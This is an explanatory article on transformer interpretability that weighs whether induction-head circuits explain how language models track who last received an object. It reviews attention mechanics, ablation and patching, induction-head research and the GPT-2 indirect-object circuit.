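# Whether induction-style attention explains how a transformer tracks who was last given an object

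## The question and the terms it needs

Entity tracking is the ability to follow people and things through a text while their situations change: who owns what, where an object lies, what a box now contains. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have this ability to a measurable degree, although most of their training consists of predicting the next word. A very small story serves as the example from here on:

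> Mary gave the ball to John. John gave the ball to Sue. The ball now belongs to

The right continuation is "Sue". Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that move information between words through many small components called attention heads. Two kinds of head, previous-token heads and induction heads, together form a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came after it. This is the best understood copying circuit in transformers, and since "Sue" already appears in the text, copying is a natural first guess at how a model produces the name. The question is whether this circuit accounts for the answer.

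The closest measurements of the ability itself involve objects that change location rather than owner. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories in which people pick up, carry and put down up to four objects, and tested whether a model gave the right final location a higher probability than a wrong one. In Pythia, a family of open models, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 89.6% at 12 billion. Two larger models from 2024, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, scored near the maximum. Human readers, working under a time limit and on a slightly easier set, reached 79.3%. Some questions concerned objects from early in the text and others objects from late in it, because a reader who just recalls the last thing mentioned would do well only on the late objects.

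### Four demands

To complete the ball story correctly, a model has to meet four requirements, and it could meet some but not others. First, the answer must be a name from the story, which rules out "him" and "Peter". Second, the name must be linked to the right object. Researchers call such an internal link, between an entity and something that belongs to it, binding. A story with only one object doesn't test this requirement, but if we insert "Tom gave the book to Ann" before the last sentence, a model that copies the latest recipient of any object will wrongly output "Ann". Third, the model must use the order of events, because John and Sue both received the ball and only the later gift counts. Fourth, it must rule out Mary and John, who no longer have the ball.

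Preferring the latest gift and discarding earlier holders are different methods that lead to the same answer in the ball story. They can lead to different answers when the ball returns to an earlier holder. If Sue gives the ball to Mary, a model that picks the latest gift outputs "Mary". A model that suppresses everyone who has ever given the ball away may not, because Mary gave it away in the first sentence. The methods also differ if Sue throws the ball into the sea, because the latest gift is still the one to Sue, but she no longer has the ball.

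"Holder" here means the entity that received the object most recently in the order of events, which can differ from the order of the words. In "John gave the ball to Sue after he got it from Mary", the last name is Mary, but the holder is Sue. In the running story, Sue is both the holder and the last name in the text. An experiment that uses only stories in which the holder is also the last name cannot distinguish a model that tracks possession from one that repeats the last name.

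### How a transformer moves a name

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, and that result stays there unless a later layer deletes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation.

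In the ball story, the final position is the "to" after "belongs". Its vector starts out with information about the word "to" and none about Sue. The information that makes "Sue" the top answer has to come from other positions, and only attention moves information between positions. The other main type of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

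An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual-stream vector xᵢ at position i by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The query at one position and the keys at that position and all earlier ones determine how strongly the head attends to each of them:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

This formula (leaving out a constant scaling factor) is the softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query at the final "to" scores 1 against the key at "Mary", 2 against "John" and 4 against "Sue". If we ignore all other tokens, the weights are about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The head then adds up the values in those proportions, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "to".

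The query and key matrices therefore determine where a head attends, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record all its attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen, so that only the copying is left to study. A head can attend to the right name and copy something other than the name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found such heads in GPT-2 small, an early model with twelve layers of twelve heads. In test sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer is "Mary", some of the heads involved passed on the position of a name, which the attention weights alone would not have revealed.

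With a single layer of heads, the final "to" could attend more to names, or to recent names, but the vector at each name would contain no information about whether that person had received the ball. In a deeper model, an early head could copy "ball" from the second sentence to the position of "Sue". Later heads compute their keys from the updated vector, so a query for "ball" can match the key at "Sue". Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because an earlier head has altered a later head's keys. In Q-composition, the earlier head alters the query, for instance by copying "ball" from the third sentence to the final "to". In V-composition, it alters what the later head copies, not where it attends. The induction circuit relies on K-composition.

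This hypothetical example would meet only some of the demands. The early head would mark "John" with "ball" in the same way, so the marks would not show the order of the gifts. The mechanism would also fail for "John gave Sue the ball", because "ball" comes after "Sue" and information cannot move back to an earlier token. The model would have to store the link at "ball" or later.

### Ablation, patching and probes

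Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much worse the model performs. A crude method is to set the component's output to zero, but later layers may depend on its usual value. Wang and colleagues instead substituted the component's average output over sentences with the same structure and unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name is present but removes which name it is. If the model's answer gets worse, the component matters, though ablation does not show what it does. If the answer barely changes, that is only weak evidence that the component doesn't matter. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, the margin between the logits of the right and wrong names fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

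Activation patching is more selective. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-specialists, uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one internal activation replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries something that distinguishes the two cases. For possession, a useful pair would be "John gave the ball to Sue" and "John took the ball from Sue", which have the same names in the same order but different holders. The choice of pair determines what the method can find. This pair would not reveal the components that make the model answer with a name rather than another kind of word, because both prompts need a name as the answer.

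*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the patch also matters. Putting an activation from the intact prompt into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting an altered activation into the intact prompt tests whether the original was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can do the job alone, restoring one restores the behaviour, but altering one changes nothing. If the job needs both heads, altering one is enough to break the behaviour, and restoring only one does not help. In either direction, the result holds only for the kind of prompt used in the experiment.

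A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one property, such as who holds the object, from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limitations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in readable form, but not that the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) treats probe results as correlations, since some other signal in earlier layers could drive both the activations and the answer. Ablation and patching provide stronger evidence because they test the effect of changing something in the model, but even a successful intervention does not prove that the experimenter has found the only mechanism, or the whole of it.

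Probes can read information from a model that the model does not use. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models stories about boxes, with instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". In CodeLlama-13B, probes at both the word "jar" and the box number could detect that the jar was gone, and they were more accurate at the number. Yet erasing the signal at the number had no effect on how the model treated the removed object, while erasing it at "jar" in the early layers made the model list the jar again.

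### What would count as an explanation

An induction account of the ball story has to pass three increasingly demanding tests: the model must have induction heads, those heads must be active in the stories, and they must do there what the account requires. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. This is a clean test, but a head that passes it may do a different job in a sentence about people. In GPT-2 small, the induction heads that Wang and colleagues found at work on the Mary and John sentences did not supply the answer, but signalled a name's position and the fact that it was a repeat.

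The heads must also be necessary, with allowance for backups. Wang and colleagues ran a demanding version of this test. Their circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's margin between the two names when all activations outside it were replaced with their averages. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The two still behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made them differ by as much as 87% of the original margin. So one of the most detailed circuits in the literature is incomplete by Wang and colleagues' own measure, and it is realistic to expect only partial success with the ball story too.

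Finally, the proposed algorithm should predict the model's errors as well as its successes, since a rule like "repeat the last name" also gets the ball story right. The GPT-2 circuit detects which name occurs twice and avoids it, so a second mention of the correct name should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added sentences like "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the addition. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the errors were not caused simply by adding a sentence.

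Tang and colleagues did the same for removal. If the effective signal sits on the object and ignores the box, a model should lose objects it ought to keep. They told models to remove a hat from a box that did not contain it, then asked about the box that did. CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the hat in 84% of cases and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. They also removed an object and later reintroduced it, as when the ball returns to Mary. Here the smaller model failed in 62% of cases and the larger in 1%. Erasing the signal repaired 66% of the smaller model's hat errors but only 24% of its errors with returning objects. The account therefore explains the hat errors fairly well but leaves many of the errors with returning objects unexplained, probably because those cases also require the model to get the order of events right.

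### The same cast with a false belief

In a variant of the story, Mary gives John the ball and leaves the room. While she is away, John gives the ball to Sue. Mary comes back, and someone asks her who has it. The holder is Sue, but Mary should answer "John".

This is a false-belief task, a test of what a character thinks after the world has changed without that character seeing it. The task comes from developmental psychology. In a 1983 experiment by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, whose abstract appears in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, children aged three to nine watched a character put an object somewhere. Someone then moved it while the character was away, and the children had to work out that the character still believed it was in its original location. The design separates belief from fact because a child who reports where the object actually is gets the question wrong.

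The belief question makes the same four demands of a language model and adds a fifth, which is to count only the gifts that Mary witnessed. The model might do this by ordinary holder tracking over a shorter list of events, or it might need a separate record of what each character has seen. A correct "John" does not distinguish between these possibilities. On its own, it also does not show that the model took Mary's absence into account, since a model that always names the first recipient would give the same answer. The test therefore needs a control story in which Mary stays and watches the second gift, so that the correct answer is "Sue".

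## How an induction circuit copies a name

Strict induction completes a sequence of the form [A][B] ... [A] with [B]. For example, given the ten tokens "Mary Smith gave the ball to John today. Mary" (counting each word and the full stop as one token), the circuit predicts "Smith" as the eleventh. It makes this prediction in two steps, each in a different layer.

The previous-token head acts first. At every position, it attends to the token just before and copies that token's identity into the current position's vector. The vector at "Smith" then encodes both "Smith" and the fact that "Mary" came before it. The head writes the copied identity into a separate part of the vector, so a later head can read which token came before without reading the current token.

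The induction head sits in a later layer. At the second "Mary", it computes its query from that token's identity. It computes its keys from the "preceded by" information, so the query matches the key at "Smith". Any other surname in that place would match equally well, because the surname's own identity affects only the value. The head copies this value to the final position, which raises the logit for "Smith".

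In symbols, let tᵢ be the vector for the token at position i. The score that the induction head at position i gives to position j is roughly

sᵢⱼ = tᵢ · W tⱼ₋₁

where W is a learned matrix that gives a high result when the two tokens are the same. The previous-token head supplies the shift from j to j − 1. Without it, the score could depend only on the tokens at i and j themselves. A head that matched identical tokens would then attend from the second "Mary" to the first and copy "Mary".

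Suppose the score at "Smith" is 6 and the scores at the other nine positions are 0. The softmax turns these into e⁶ ≈ 403 for "Smith" and e⁰ = 1 for each of the others, so "Smith" gets 403 / (403 + 9) ≈ 0.98 of the weight. The head's output is then almost exactly the value at "Smith". A longer text needs a larger gap between the scores. With 1,000 positions, a score of 6 would give "Smith" only 0.29 of the weight, and a score of about 12 would give it 0.99.

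If the ten tokens contained both "Mary Smith" and "Mary Jones" before the last "Mary", and both surnames scored 6, each surname would get just under half the weight. The rule [A][B] ... [A] does not favor the later match. A real head may favor it, because information about position can also affect the scores.

### Evidence from two-layer models

Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in 2021 in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs, which are small enough that they could read much of the algorithm directly from the weights. They compared these transformers with one-layer models, which also copy a great deal. In one, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied. But a head in a one-layer model can only attend to tokens that are plausible continuations of the current one, according to statistics learned in training. For example, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) keeps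 "Ralph" whole after a space but may split it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere. Some heads attended from "R" to an earlier whole "Ralph" and predicted "alph". The two-layer circuit can predict the second token of a pair from the first if the pair appeared earlier in the text, even if the model did not learn in training that the two go together.

The main example was the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, in which the tokenizer splits "Dursley" and "Potters" into pieces. When a name came up again, the induction heads attended to the earlier copy of the next piece. In these examples, the circuit only finishes a name that the text has already begun, whereas in the ball story the model has to choose which name to begin.

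In ordinary prose, the heads could be relying on familiar word combinations, so Elhage and colleagues also tested them on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The researchers then examined two matrices in each head's weights, one used for matching and one for copying. They measured how strongly each matrix maps tokens to themselves by calculating the share of its eigenvalues that are positive. All the induction heads were at the extreme positive end for both matrices, as the proposed algorithm requires. The researchers warned that this measure doesn't strictly prove that a matrix copies.

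One of the paper's diagrams was later corrected because a software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also depended on a head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous one. So even in this tiny model, the circuit was slightly more complex than the two-step description.

In a comment printed with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication that measured how much of the behaviour the description covers. His team also used two-layer attention-only models. Ablating a head increases the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. The team instead replaced the head's attention scores with those of an idealised rule, and measured how much of the increase this avoided.

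For the previous-token head, a rule of attending exactly one token back recovered 99% of the loss difference, so the head does almost exactly what its name suggests. For the induction head, the rule was to attend to exact [A][B] ... [A] matches and to the first token of the text, where such heads attend by default if they find no match. This recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens, so that "Mary Ann" predicts "Smith" if "Mary Ann Smith" came earlier, recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained. The induction head's copying was also partly approximate, extending to tokens similar in meaning to the one it attended to.

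A later post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested a similar simple account in another two-layer attention-only model. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs where the hypothesis implies the swap should make no difference, then check whether the model still performs as well. The post validates claims about which components matter, but its hypothesis is neither fully specific nor fully understandable to people.

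### The change during training

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues made the much broader claim that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start. They studied 34 models. The small ones had one to six layers, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

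Because reading the algorithm from the weights is much harder in models with MLPs, researchers relied on the random-token test to identify induction heads. To pass, a head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The test doesn't show how the head does this. The researchers saw evidence that GPT-2 has a version that works without a previous-token head. In this version, an earlier head attends from the second "Mary" to the first and copies the first one's position in the text. The induction head then uses that position to attend to the token right after the first "Mary". This mechanism uses Q-composition rather than K-composition but gives the same prediction.

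"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" first presents evidence from timing, comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when probabilities are converted with the natural logarithm). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability, on average, at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, did not show the change.

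In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, Olsson and colleagues followed the loss on two tokens through training, and both changed as the account predicts. The last piece of "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict because the phrase occurs several times. The first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict. "Mrs" had come before "Dursley" both times it appeared earlier, so after the transition the model wrongly predicted the first piece of "Dursley" again. A circuit that repeats earlier pairings will make the same kind of mistake about possession, because every gift changes which person is paired with the object.

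Timing alone can't separate cause from coincidence, so they also altered the architecture. They gave each head a learned number a between 0 and 1 and replaced its key at position j with a mixture:

k′ⱼ = a kⱼ + (1 − a) kⱼ₋₁

The key at "Smith" can now contain information about "Mary" without an earlier head, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual. This supports the idea that one-layer models had failed to develop it because they lacked access to the previous token, but it doesn't rule out that larger models also learn other mechanisms.

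The most direct evidence came from ablation. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time, at many points in training, while keeping the attention patterns of later heads fixed. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but the results were harder to interpret because attention layers and MLPs can produce an effect jointly and similar heads can hide each other's importance. They considered the evidence only suggestive that induction heads were the main mechanism in the models with MLPs.

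"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has no ablations for its large models, partly because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than the model. For those models, the evidence that induction heads play a dominant role is correlational and comes from only 14 or 15 snapshots per model. The paper also notes that the transition might be the point when a model learns to combine layers at all, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. If so, induction heads could appear alongside a general improvement without causing most of it. Holder tracking, which probably needs several layers to work together, could be one of those other mechanisms.

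### What later work confirmed and revised

The abruptness now has a theoretical explanation, at least for the first half of the circuit. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single attention layer that learns to output the previous token at each position. It derives which attention pattern the training data favour as the number of examples grows, and compares the prediction with trained networks. With 20 examples, the layer spread its attention evenly over the sequence. At around 300, the loss dropped suddenly and the layer began to attend more to the previous token, a pattern that was sharp by 800.

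The jump depended on the softmax. With linear attention, which omits it, the layer moved gradually towards the same pattern. Lavie and colleagues therefore give a reason why a previous-token head can form suddenly, but their model is much simpler than a language model. It has only one layer, learns from labelled answers and performs only the shift by one position, not the matching and copying that follow.

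Larger language models have at least one other route besides strict copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Pythia. Besides the familiar heads that copy one token at a time, they found what they call concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names.

To separate heads that carry only the next token from heads that carry more, one study used activation patching on repeated sequences. The researchers put a multi-token word, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"), after a run of random tokens, repeated the run, and stopped at "w". They took each head's output from the position just before "w" and inserted it into a version of the prompt whose first half contained other tokens. If this raised the probability of "ax", which comes two tokens after that position,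 the head probably carried more than the next token. The largest effects were at least three times smaller when random tokens replaced the word, so these heads do not simply copy any string of tokens.

The token heads and concept heads also attended to different parts of a word. For example, "windowpane" was split into "window", "p" and "ane". When the word was about to appear again, the token heads attended to "window", the next token to output, while the concept heads attended to "ane", the last token, where models usually store the meaning of the whole word.

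Feucht and colleagues confirmed the difference by ablation. They gave the models a list of ten words followed by the beginning of a parallel list, which could contain translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama-2, removing the token heads ruined the copying of nonsense tokens but left translation largely intact. Removing the concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not exact copying. Llama-2 could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because either route was enough. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated verbatim. Results for the other models were similar, although Pythia's were less clear for the token heads.

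This extends causal evidence about induction heads to much larger models than those Olsson and colleagues ran ablations on, but it supports a narrower claim: token heads are necessary for copying meaningless sequences, and much less necessary when the text has a meaning that another route can carry. The difference between the routes was also smaller for single-token words. Common first names such as "Sue" are often single tokens, so a correct "Sue" would not show which kind of head had copied it.

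The larger claim about in-context learning has also been challenged. According to Feucht and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt argued in 2025 that few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, depends mainly on function vector heads rather than induction heads. Function vector heads carry information about which task to perform, such as giving the opposite of a word. Their argument doesn't directly contradict Olsson and colleagues, who measured how loss falls over the course of a text rather than performance on tasks. But we can't infer from Olsson and colleagues' result that token induction heads are the main mechanism behind every ability that uses the context.

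### Three meanings of "induction"

Researchers have extended the term "induction head" well beyond the circuit for "Mary Smith", so whether induction explains the ball story depends on how broad a definition one accepts.

A strict induction head matches the current token to earlier occurrences of the same token. The ball story ends in "The ball now belongs to", so the current token is "to", which occurs twice earlier, once before "John" and once before "Sue". Strict induction therefore excludes Mary, whose name never follows "to", but leaves John and Sue tied. If the story instead ended in "The owner of the ball is", there would be no earlier "is" to match and the circuit would have nothing to copy, so a model that still answered "Sue" would have to be using another mechanism.

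In a looser sense of induction, the match, the copied content or both can depend on meaning. Olsson and colleagues already suspected that this happens in large models. In their 13-billion-parameter model, a head that passed the random-token test also attended to the right words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another head handled lists of word pairs in which each kind of pair had a numerical label, such as 0 for a month and an animal. When the model had to predict a label, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier labels for the same kind of pair. These heads do more than match identical tokens, but the researchers could not trace the mechanism in a model that large.

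Concept induction heads fit this looser sense because they copy a word's meaning without its language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of about 80 of these heads from a prompt that translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and patched them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. Llama-2 then produced the Chinese word for "child".

"Semantic induction head" is a separate term for a head that attends to one word and raises the logit of a related one. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for such heads in InternLM2-1.8B in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*. In their illustration, a head attends to "pen" and promotes "nice", which describes it, or "writing", which is its use. They scored each head by how much of its boost to earlier words went to the related one. For links between a verb and its subject or object, the best heads scored close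 to 0.3, compared with less than 0.1 for an arbitrary word. These heads formed at about the same time in training as the model's ability to discover patterns in examples. Ren and colleagues infer that the heads play a crucial role in that ability, but the evidence is correlational.

The relations in these experiments, such as the one between a verb and its object, don't change as the text goes on, whereas the ball is linked first to John and then to Sue. A head of this kind could attend to "ball" and promote "Sue", but it would need a way to favor Sue over John. Matching by meaning has a similar problem. It could connect "belongs to" with "gave the ball to" and so handle a reworded question, but both gifts fit the question equally well, so it can't distinguish Sue from John. Induction in the looser sense therefore also needs something that represents the order of events.

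The broadest sense, match-and-copy attention, covers any head that finds a position by matching stored information and copies something from it. Suppose an earlier layer has written "current holder of the ball" into the vector at "Sue". A later head could match this mark and copy the name. Match-and-copy attention would then have produced the answer, but it would not explain the tracking itself, which includes how the mark came to be at "Sue" and why "John" no longer had it.

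This broad sense may apply to almost any retrieval. A model that takes a name from earlier in the text has to move it by attention, and nearly always does so with a head that selects a position and copies from it. The heads that output the right name in GPT-2 small fit this description, as do the lookbacks that researchers have found in models processing stories about beliefs. The description does exclude a few possibilities, such as a head that always attends a fixed number of tokens back, or a model that reaches "Sue" only by lowering the logits of the other names. But we learn little about how a model tracks who has the ball by finding that it uses match-and-copy attention.

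A more informative claim would specify what the head matches, what it copies and which earlier component wrote the information it matches. Activation patching can then test each part. If an experimenter moves the supposed "current holder" mark from "Sue" to "John" without changing the story's words, a model that relies on the mark should answer "John", while a model that relies only on strict induction should give the same answer as before.

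## What small models show about tracking names

The most detailed account of how a transformer chooses between names comes from Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small. They gave the model sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because the answer, "Mary", is the indirect object of "gave". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average margin was 3.56, and a margin of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

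A simple rule finds the answer: list the names so far, discard any that has occurred twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit's 26 heads carry out this rule. They sort the heads into seven classes, including previous-token heads and induction heads.

### From the answer back to its sources

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a refined form of activation patching that they call path patching. It changes only what one head passes directly to a chosen receiver, such as the logits or another head's queries. All other heads keep their original values, whereas ordinary patching lets every later component respond to the change. They took the replacement values from a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, so these values contained no information about which name occurred twice.

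Three heads near the end of the model, called name mover heads, did the most to raise the logit of "Mary" above that of "John". From the final "to", they gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the vector at a name by each head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name, and looked at which tokens this promoted. For all three heads, the name itself was among the top five in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

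Two more heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, which makes the model less confident in the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the loss when the model is wrong. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and found one active head of this kind. That head may have a more specific role, demoting the repeated name without interfering with the heads that promote the other one.

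Name movers copy whatever name they attend to, so the choice between Mary and John depends on where they attend. Using path patching, Wang and colleagues found four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) that alter the name movers' queries. They call these S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. The heads attend from the final "to" mainly to the second "John", and the information they copy from there makes the name movers attend less to the first "John". When the researchers patched the S-inhibition heads' effect on these queries, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

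The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the name that occurred twice and the position of its first occurrence. To separate them, the researchers took the heads' outputs from altered sentences in which one signal was intact and the other was reversed or unrelated. The table gives the margin between the right and wrong names after each change. A negative number means the model scored "John" higher.

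| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two signals roughly add up. If p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name signal, then

margin ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. Reversing only the position signal makes the model prefer "John", even though the name signal still marks John as the one to avoid. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the dominant part of the signal as an instruction not to attend to the first (or second) name in the opening clause. The circuit mostly tracks people by their position in the sentence, and it needs the actual name only when a name mover copies it at the end.

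The position signal probably encodes the distance between the two mentions of John. When the researchers took the signal from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the mentions, the margin barely changed (3.57 instead of 3.56).

### Induction heads that flag a repeated name

The S-inhibition heads read from the second "John", so earlier heads must have brought the position of the first "John" there. Duplicate-token heads do this by attending from the second "John" straight to the first. Induction heads do it by attending from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". They can find "went" because previous-token heads have marked it as preceded by "John".

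This is the strict induction circuit. Wang and colleagues confirmed that its two main induction heads behave as expected on repeated random tokens. They found no significant evidence of the alternative version, which works through the induction head's query.

In their familiar role, induction heads would raise the logit of "went" at the second "John", as if "John went" were about to repeat. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output, which carries information about whether and where "John" occurred before, to keep the model from copying "John" as the answer.

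Patching supports this reading and shows that the duplicate-token and induction heads contribute almost entirely position information. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with ones carrying an altered position signal, the margin fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they used outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions, it fell less than 8% as much.

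The circuit needs both the induction route and the duplicate-token route to maintain the margin. With everything outside the circuit replaced by averages, the margin was about 3.1. It fell to 1.31 without the two previous-token heads, to 0.97 without the four heads classed as induction heads (two of which have rather diffuse attention), and to 0.60 without the three duplicate-token heads. The full model may lose less of the margin when these heads are removed, since averaging everything else takes away possible substitutes.

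In the ball story, induction heads could likewise be flagging "John" as a repeat instead of copying "Sue". Telling these apart would require patching the heads' output and checking whether this transfers a name or a position.

### How well the labels fit the heads

The class names describe what the heads do on one kind of sentence, and some heads fit their labels loosely. Of the eight backup name movers, which take over when the three regular ones are removed, four resemble the regular ones, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mostly to John. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this. They also did not determine how the induction heads' output becomes a position signal.

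Later studies used different methods and found much the same structure. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) split GPT-2 small's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The resulting circuit used the same two main induction heads, but its name movers, S-inhibition heads and previous-token heads overlapped only partly with the earlier list.

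That study also found that in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the name movers attended to "Mary" using a feature in its key that the study calls "consecutive entity". The vector at a name can therefore include the fact that it came after another name. Wang and colleagues had passed over this because they concentrated on the name movers' queries, reasoning that the key at a name so early in the sentence could not contain much that was useful for the task.

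Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the weight matrices of individual heads into independent directions. They found that a single name mover has several overlapping functions, and that only a small share of its directions matter for the indirect-object task. Consistent with this, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reports that part of the indirect-object circuit also works on a task about coloured objects, where it copies one item from a list of options. These heads may therefore have no special connection with people, gifts or grammar.

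### Predicting who will receive something

The sentence about the drink stops just before the recipient's name, while John still has the drink, and the model predicts who will get it. In the ball story, both gifts are complete and the question is who has the ball now. The tasks look alike because both end in "to" and have a name as the answer, but only the second requires the model to work out who has the object from a series of events.

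The sentence templates that Wang and colleagues used do not require a model to track who has an object. Two of the 15 contain no object at all. In these, two people have a long argument, and one of them "said to" the other. In four more, the subject only "decided" or "wanted" to give something, so the gift may never take place. Avoiding the repeated name gives the right answer every time, because people seldom give things to themselves or address themselves by name. This rule does not depend on the object, the verb or anyone's possessions.

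The templates also never include a second gift, so the model never has to reject an earlier recipient, and they never present two objects that belong to different people. Of the ball story's four demands, the task tests only the first, that the answer be a name from the text, and a limited form of ruling a person out. GPT-2 small rules out John because his name has occurred twice, whereas in the ball story John is wrong because he gave the ball away.

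### A single layer without induction

The circuit in GPT-2 small is elaborate for such a simple rule. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small models from scratch on a version of the task without any language. Each input was two different names from a set of six, then one of the two again, then a marker where the model had to answer. After "John, Mary, John", the right answer is "Mary". The models had no MLPs and a residual stream only eight numbers wide.

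With one attention head, the model gave each of the two names in the input a probability of about one half. It attended about equally to both names in the opening pair and copied both, narrowing six names to two without identifying the correct one. With two heads in the same layer, it solved the task perfectly.

The two heads divide the work by adding and subtracting. Write c for the direction that raises the logit of the correct name and w for the direction that raises the wrong one. The first head attends to both names of the opening pair, and its output is closest to c + w. The output of the second head is closest to c − w. Added together, the two outputs give

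(c + w) + (c − w) = 2c

and the wrong name cancels out. The match is approximate, because the second head also contributes something in the direction of c + w.

Neither head's work is useful without the other's. The first head brings in the candidate names without ranking them. The second, according to Adhikari, attends to both the repeated name and the name in the opening pair that isn't repeated, and supplies the contrast between them. Part of its copying weight matrix reverses the sign of its input, so attention to a name can lower that name's logit.

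The second head can favour the unrepeated name only on average over many inputs, through the way the softmax divides attention among all the names. In a one-layer model, the key at each name can depend only on that name and its position. So for a given opening pair, say John and Mary, the ratio between the attention on those two mentions is the same whichever name is repeated. Unlike the GPT-2 circuit, the head does not first detect a repeat and then use it to direct attention.

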